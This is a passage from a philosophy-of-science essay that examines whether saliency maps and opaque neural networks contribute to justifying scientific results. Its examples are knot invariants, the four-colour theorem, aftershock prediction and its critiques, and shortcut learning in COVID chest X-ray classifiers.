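The first two rows cover the most damaging mistakes, including those that noisy gradients could cause, though the second could still miss a feature such as the injectivity radius, which matters mainly for rare knots. Checking the third would only require training three more networks, each without one of the chosen features. The last two rows matter less to someone who wants a formula and can prove it, but they matter a lot to someone who claims that λ is *the* quantity behind the signature.

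Retraining gives the same result however people chose the features. If Lackenby had guessed the three cusp measurements, 78% accuracy would have been equally good evidence that they were enough. This fits Duede's view that saliency supplied candidates and other work supported them. One successful retraining is also weak evidence of how reliable saliency is in general, since it doesn't show how often the method would pick the right features in similar problems.

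Some recent tests address this with artificial datasets. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) describes datasets of 5,000 examples with 20 features, of which only the first five affect the label, so the correct scores are known in advance. Someone could run a similar test on the knot data by inventing a target, such as the volume multiplied by the real part of μ, training the same kind of network to predict it, and checking whether those two features get the highest saliency scores. Repeating this with many invented targets would give an error rate for saliency on the knot data while preserving the real relations among the features.

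## Is saliency needed to justify the result?

Suppose such a test showed that saliency usually picks the wrong features on the knot data. Mathematicians would have a reason to stop using it, but no reason to doubt the knot theorem, which has a proof. Duede's claim that saliency is not required for justification is easy to accept in this case. But scientists also use trained networks to reach results that nobody can prove. Independent data or theory supports some of these results, while others have little support beyond the network's accuracy.

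### Results with a proof

Some statements from the knot research have weaker support than the theorem. The mathematicians suggest, based on the knots they computed, that 0.3 may be large enough for the constant in the theorem. A single new knot could refute that suggestion. Saliency doesn't support it either.

Saliency does support one claim in the work on permutations, that extremal swaps are unusually common among the salient nodes. This describes how a trained network responds to its inputs, and the gradients are the evidence for it. Duede's claim about justification therefore holds for the results about knots and permutations, but not for results about the network. He would probably accept this, since he treats the theorem as the finding and the network as a way of reaching it.

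In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024, later published in *Philosophy of Science*), Duede and Davey use the four-colour theorem to examine whether a network's output could ever take the place of a proof. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. In Duede and Davey's somewhat simplified account, Appel and Haken reduced the problem in 1977 to showing that each of 1,834 graphs can be coloured this way. A supercomputer took more than a month to check them, and no person could read through the whole calculation.

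Some philosophers concluded that the theorem was now an empirical result, because believing it meant trusting that carefully written programs give correct answers. Duede and Davey disagree, following Tyler Burge, who compared the computer to a mathematician's memory. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma yesterday relies on the proof, not on an experiment about how good their memory is. Similarly, the program carried out reasoning that Appel and Haken understood, and they could have said at any moment which graph it was checking and how.

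Duede and Davey then imagine a network trained to recognise graphs that can be coloured with four colours. It has never made a mistake on a test graph, and it classifies all 1,834 graphs as colourable. Because nobody knows how it decides, Duede and Davey say that its answers give only inductive support, which falls short of a proof. If the network made no mistakes on 100,000 test graphs, we could be 95% confident that its error rate on similar graphs is below roughly 3 in 100,000. An error rate at that limit would still give about a 5% chance of at least one mistake over 1,834 graphs. Those graphs may also differ from the test graphs.

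A saliency map could show which edges of a graph the network's answer is most sensitive to, but not that a colouring exists. A list of each node's colour would show that, and anyone could check it by going through the edges one at a time.

### Proofs that only a computer can check

A network can also produce a proof too long for anyone to read. Duede and Davey argue that people can still gain mathematical knowledge from it by using a proof checker, an ordinary program that confirms that a proof starts from accepted axioms and that each step follows from earlier ones by a standard rule. People understand how the checker works, even if they know nothing about how the network found the proof, so their knowledge comes from the checker's output rather than the network's.

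This is a stronger version of Duede's point about the knots. In that case, mathematicians wrote the proof themselves, so the network's opacity could not affect it. With a proof checker, the opaque system can write every line without weakening the justification. Knowing which words of the problem influenced the system would not help anyone decide whether a line follows from the ones before it.

The checker confirms that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to verify that the statement means what they think it does. If someone accidentally defined "hyperbolic knot" so that no knot qualified, the computer could confirm almost any theorem about hyperbolic knots. Mathematicians prevent this by reading the definitions and the final statement, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

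The question became practical in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. The same opaque model produced both groups, so the difference in how much people should trust them comes from the checking. If the claimed proof of the combinatorial invariance conjecture is correct, it settles the conjecture, no matter how little anyone understands the model that wrote it.

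### A network that predicts aftershocks

Duede's other example is a useful test because it concerns earthquakes, where proofs are not available. In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, DeVries, Viégas and colleagues (2018) divided the rock around each large earthquake, or mainshock, into cubes five kilometres across. They trained a network to predict which cubes would contain at least one aftershock in the following year.

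A mainshock changes the stress in the surrounding rock. Six numbers describe this change at any point, three for pushing or pulling along different directions and three for shearing. The network received 12 features: the absolute values of these six numbers and the same values with a minus sign. It had six hidden layers of 50 units each and 13,451 adjustable numbers.

DeVries and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen cube with aftershocks than to a randomly chosen cube without them. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. On mainshocks held back from training, the network had an AUC of 0.849. Coulomb failure stress change, a widely used criterion that estimates whether the mainshock pushed nearby faults closer to slipping, had an AUC of 0.583.

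Most cubes contain no aftershocks, so even the network's positive predictions were usually wrong. Only about 6% of the cubes to which it gave a probability above one half contained an aftershock, compared with 3% for the Coulomb criterion.

DeVries and colleagues did not use saliency. They ran the network on idealised earthquakes, including one on a straight fault 60 kilometres long, and compared the resulting map with 40 known quantities. Three of these each accounted for more than 98% of the variation in the network's map:

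- the maximum change in shear stress
- the von Mises yield criterion, which engineers use to predict when a material will start to deform permanently
- the sum of the absolute values of the six stress changes.

Duede presents this as a case without an interpretive step, but the researchers seem to have interpreted the network without using gradients. They studied the function it had learned and described it in physical terms, without looking inside the network or ranking its inputs. They also call the learned pattern "physically interpretable".

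In a footnote to the preprint, Duede adds that none of the relevant quantities are among the network's inputs, so there is no reason to think that the network represents them explicitly. This is misleading for the sum of absolute values, because it is exactly the sum of six of the 12 inputs, which a single unit could calculate.

Duede could have made his point more strongly for the von Mises criterion. Suppose a mainshock changes the stress by 1 unit in each of two perpendicular directions, and everything else is zero. The von Mises value is 1. If one change is −1 instead, the value rises to about 1.73. The network's 12 inputs are identical in both cases, because they contain only absolute values and their negatives. The network therefore cannot have calculated the von Mises criterion exactly, even though its map closely resembled the criterion's map for the idealised earthquakes. So a close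 match between a network's output and a known quantity doesn't show that the network uses that quantity.

But this doesn't affect the evidence that the quantities predict aftershocks. DeVries and colleagues also tested two of them directly on the real aftershocks, and both had an AUC of about 0.847, almost the same as the network's. Anyone with the data can repeat that test without a network, much as anyone can read the knot proof.

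### Two numbers instead of 13,451

Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, examined what the deep network had added by comparing it with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability and is equivalent to a network with a single unit. Their model used the sum of absolute stress changes as its only feature and had two adjustable numbers, yet it performed as well as the deep network.

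They then left out stress altogether. Their second model uses the distance *r* from a cube to the part of the fault that broke, and the average distance *d* that the two sides of the fault slipped past each other, both in metres:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−[10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ *r* + 1.16 log₁₀ *d*])).

| Model | Adjustable numbers | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Coulomb failure stress change | Not fitted to the aftershocks | 0.58 |
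| Deep network with 12 stress features | 13,451 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression with one stress feature | 2 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression with distance and slip | 3 | 0.86 |

People can read this model directly. If the fault slipped by 1 metre, the predicted probability is about 0.71 at a distance of 10 kilometres and falls to one half at about 24 kilometres. Four times as much slip doubles that distance to about 49 kilometres, because the weight on distance is twice the size of the weight on slip. (These probabilities are far too high as forecasts for a real cube, since the training data contained equal numbers of cubes with and without aftershocks. They are still useful for ranking the cubes.)

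Mignan told Synced, in *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019), that the problem had been simple from the start. The network took one cube at a time, with 12 features, instead of a whole map. *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)* (2019) describes another network that takes all 65,536 cells of a map as features. Davis's criticism of the knot study is much like Mignan's.

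Meade, one of the researchers behind the aftershock network, replied that a core result of the original paper was that a simpler model could approximate the network. The paper did show this for the stress quantities, with an AUC of 0.847. But the reply doesn't fully address the model that uses only distance and slip, which suggests that the stress calculations may not be needed for this level of accuracy.

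### The dispute over the test data

The data scientist Rajiv Shah (2019) separately criticized the accuracy figures. In *Stand Up for Best Practices*, he argued that the study suffered from data leakage, meaning that information from the test data reached the model during training. His main evidence was that the network did better on the test data than on the training data. In his code repository, *Issues with Deep Learning of Aftershocks by DeVries*, he also got similar results after training on only 1,500 rows of data, compared with 4.7 million in the original.

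DeVries and colleagues had 199 reconstructions of how faults slipped, but these described only 118 distinct mainshocks. Dividing the reconstructions at random could have caused leakage, with the same earthquake appearing in both training and test data. They say that they divided the data by mainshock, which prevents this, and they also ran further tests with one reconstruction per mainshock. However, two large earthquakes that occur close together can share some aftershocks, and dividing by mainshock would not prevent this overlap.

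A higher score on the test data is odd, but it doesn't establish leakage by itself. The test data contained only 57 reconstructions, and the network's AUC varied between earthquakes, from 0.77 for one in Taiwan in 1999 to 0.96 for the 1995 Kobe earthquake. The test data may have included more of the easier earthquakes. A model with two adjustable numbers can memorise very little, so its success also makes it less likely that the result depended on memorised examples.

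That also counts against Mignan's claim to Synced that the network was "significantly overfitting". A network overfits when it learns accidental details of its training data and then does worse on new data. Rajiv Shah found the reverse. Mignan's criticism is stronger if he meant the network was much more complicated than it needed to be.

*Nature* declined to correct the paper. According to Rajiv Shah, the journal told him that the researchers were mainly using machine learning to gain insight into the natural world and were not concerned with the details of the algorithm. DeVries and Meade replied similarly, but more sharply. This defence resembles Duede's, because it places the network in the context of discovery and holds it to a lower standard there.

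The defence is only partly convincing. A network used for discovery doesn't have to meet the standard of a proof, but its accuracy was the reason for taking the learned pattern seriously. If leakage had produced that accuracy, the researchers would have had no good reason to look for quantities that resembled the network's map. Leakage is also common. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* lists 648 affected papers across 30 fields, as of its 2024 update.

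### What the criticism does to Duede's example

Duede's point about justification still holds. Seismologists can find out whether a stress quantity predicts aftershocks by testing it on aftershocks. They don't need to know how the network worked, and a saliency ranking of its 12 inputs would add nothing to the test.

Duede's account of the discovery has more serious problems. He writes that geophysicists had not previously considered the three quantities relevant. But DeVries and colleagues say that earlier studies had successfully used several of the quantities, including shear stress changes, and they describe only the sum of absolute values as new, to their knowledge. Mignan and Broccardo report that several of the same researchers had already obtained an AUC of about 0.85 in 2017 by ranking such quantities without a deep network. If so, the network confirmed an earlier finding, and Duede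 needs a different example of a network that led scientists to something new.

Duede also describes the outcome as an improved theory, justified by its fit with physical principles and its accuracy. DeVries and colleagues claim less. They say the quantities "may control earthquake triggering", and in AFP's *OK computer* (2018), DeVries called the work "a motivating beginning, rather than an ending".

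The model using distance and slip shows why this caution was appropriate. Stress changes are largest near the fault, so a model based on stress and one based on distance will rank many cubes in the same order. High accuracy therefore can't show which of the two matters physically. Saliency could not have shown it either, because distance was not among the network's inputs. Telling the two explanations apart would require testing them where their predictions differ, such as in cubes close to the fault where the calculated stress change is small.

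### When the network's output is the claim

Sometimes people use the network's output directly, as when a doctor acts on its diagnosis, so they have no separate result to test. Duede grants that opacity matters in these cases, and says people will usually need access to the network's high-level logic before they can validate its output.

Whether a network belongs in this category depends on how people use it. In his preprint, Duede gives protein structure prediction as a case where opacity prevents people from evaluating a finding. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, lists the same application among those where a network only proposes candidates for someone to verify. Both descriptions can be right, because a biologist might confirm a predicted structure in the laboratory or might rely on the network and go straight on to design a drug.

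Ratti (2026) makes a similar point about cancer research in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. A model with too many parts to follow is of little use to biologists who want to explain how a tumour develops. But they can still use it to sort tumours into molecular types, because they can compare its classes with clinical and laboratory measurements. He adds that a field that depends on opaque models may come to aim for classification rather than explanation.

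Independent checks are not always available, though. Scorzato mentions safety systems that must act immediately, and cases where people need to know how many instances a network has missed. Suppose a hospital confirms every positive result with a laboratory test but sends home everyone whose result is negative. The tests will reveal false alarms, but not the infected patients the network missed.

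### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays with very high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined such networks in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the available data but has little to do with the disease. In the training data, images of infected patients often came from different sources than images of uninfected ones, so anything that distinguished the sources, such as the style of the letters marking a patient's left or right side, also predicted the diagnosis.

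The networks did extremely well on new images from the same sources and much worse on images from other hospitals. This showed that the original accuracy figures did not apply elsewhere, but not why, since the other hospitals might also have had different patients or scanners.

Saliency maps suggested a reason. DeGrave and colleagues made them with a relative of integrated gradients, and the maps highlighted parts of the lungs but also the lettering and the edges of the images. They also trained a second network to make images of infected patients look uninfected, and the reverse. This network altered the lettering too, which supported the evidence from the maps. The most direct test of a suspected shortcut is to change only that part of the image and run the diagnostic network again.

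DeGrave and colleagues argue that saliency was needed in addition to tests at other hospitals, because those hospitals may share the same shortcut. Imagine a network that looks only at the style of lettering, and suppose that half the patients at each hospital are infected. If a hospital uses one style for everyone, the network is right half the time, and the test exposes the problem. But another hospital might X-ray its sickest patients in bed, with a portable machine that prints the same lettering as the infected images in the training data. If staff use this machine for 90% of infected patients and 10% of the others, the network is right 90% of the time, so a test there would look reassuring even though the network ignores the lungs.

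So saliency can help justify the result here, though it can't for a theorem. A map that highlights lettering gives a doctor a reason to doubt the network's answers, even if the network's accuracy is excellent. A map that highlights the lungs is weaker evidence in the network's favour, since the output could still depend on the brightness of the whole image or on how the patient was positioned.

### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

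DeGrave and colleagues recognised lettering as irrelevant when they saw it highlighted. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how well explanation methods work when the user doesn't know what to look for. They planted artificial clues in training images, including medical ones, so they knew which networks relied on a shortcut. Some clues were visible, such as a piece of text, and another was a slight blur.

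The tested methods, including saliency maps, were ineffective when the user did not know about the clue, especially when the clue was a blur. A blur has no location of its own, so a map cannot mark it separately. If the map highlights the usual outline of a bone, the user has no reason to suspect that the network is responding to its sharpness.

They also found false alarms, where maps highlighted a clue the network did not use. Clark and colleagues' watermark experiments support this finding. A doctor who rejected every network whose map highlighted lettering might therefore reject some good ones.

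Saliency can still be useful in hospitals, but these results limit what it can do. It can point to a possible shortcut, and changing the image can then confirm it or rule it out. A map that shows nothing suspicious is weak evidence that the network has no shortcut.

### Track record or transparency?

If we can't use saliency to certify a diagnostic network, we need either better knowledge of how the network works or better evidence that it works. Creel argues for transparency partly because it helps people find artifacts, and lettering on an X-ray is a good example of one. Someone who knew the network's algorithm could discover that it relied on the lettering before it failed at a hospital.

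Durán and Formanek (2018) defend the other option in *Grounds for Trust*. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that people can be justified in believing a computer's result if a reliable process produced it, even when they can't follow the process. They wrote about computer simulations, and they name four sources of evidence for reliability:

- tests of whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether the results match the world
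- tests of whether the results hold up when the assumptions change
- the record of similar methods, including their failures
- the judgement of experts.

Nothing on this list requires a saliency map, although an expert might use one. But the list fits simulations better than trained networks. Physicists can defend the equations they wrote for a weather simulation and check whether the program solves them. A diagnostic network has no such equations, so its justification depends more on comparison with real patients.

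Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that a record of accurate predictions is not enough to justify trust in a network. Networks that are equally accurate on the test data can behave very differently in use. And if rare events are more common in the world than in the test data, even a large test will underestimate the risk. He also argues that scientists can't trust a network in the same way they trust a thermometer or a human expert, because they stand in a different relation to the process that produces its answers. He still thinks trust in a network can be justified, but in a way philosophers have yet to describe.

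Scorzato reaches a related conclusion from the theory of measurement errors. Collecting more data reduces the errors that come from a limited random sample, but not systematic errors, such as those from a shortcut shared by every hospital in the study. To estimate systematic errors, people need assumptions about how the model could go wrong, and he thinks they can plausibly assess those assumptions only if the model is interpretable. He means knowledge of the model as a whole, which a saliency map of one patient's X-ray doesn't provide.

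Reliabilists reasonably reply that doctors have long used treatments whose mechanisms they did not understand, because trials showed that they worked, and that demanding a full explanation of every network would rule out some that save lives. Their position is strongest when the true answer becomes known soon after each prediction, because a hospital can then keep measuring the network's accuracy on its own patients. When answers come late or never, or conditions change faster than the accuracy record can be updated, their position is weakest and knowing what the network responds to would be especially valuable. Current saliency methods provide only part of that knowledge.

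### Is a reason to pursue a hypothesis epistemic?

In the knot case, Duede can accept all of this and still say that saliency played no part in justifying the result. But he also claims that it added nothing of epistemic relevance, even earlier, when the mathematicians were choosing what to work on. Whether he is right depends partly on whether reasons for that choice count as epistemic.

Laudan (1981), in *Why was the logic of discovery abandoned?*, separated having an idea from pursuing it. An idea may come from a dream, and there may be little to say about whether the dreamer was rational to have it. But people can give better or worse reasons for deciding to spend a year on it. Pursuit therefore lies between discovery and the final judgement of whether a theory is true.

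Duede keeps both stages within the context of discovery, which makes his verdict on saliency look simpler than it is. Some reasons for pursuing a hypothesis, such as a grant or an idle computer, have nothing to do with whether it is true, while others raise the probability that the work will succeed. Suppose there are 12 features, which form 220 possible sets of three, and exactly one set leads to a theorem. Without further information, each set has about a 0.5% probability of being the right one. If saliency picks the right set in half of all similar problems, the set it picks has a 50% probability of being right. A computer twice as fast would halve the time needed to test the sets without changing any of these probabilities.

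The saliency scores saved computation and also gave the mathematicians evidence about where to look. Duede's phrase "computational expediency" describes only the saving, but his account of networks suggests that the evidence is epistemic too. He writes that networks' outputs provide "reasons to or evidence for pursuit" of some lines of inquiry over others, and that inductive support is "epistemically sufficient" to guide this choice. If this is true of a network's accuracy, it should also be true of saliency scores from the same network.

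The aftershock study shows that such reasons depend on the facts. The network scored 0.85 and the Coulomb criterion 0.58, which gave seismologists a strong reason to look for a better measure of stress. That reason weakened when a model using distance and slip reached 0.86. This was because they had learned something about what predicts aftershocks, not because their funding or computers had changed.
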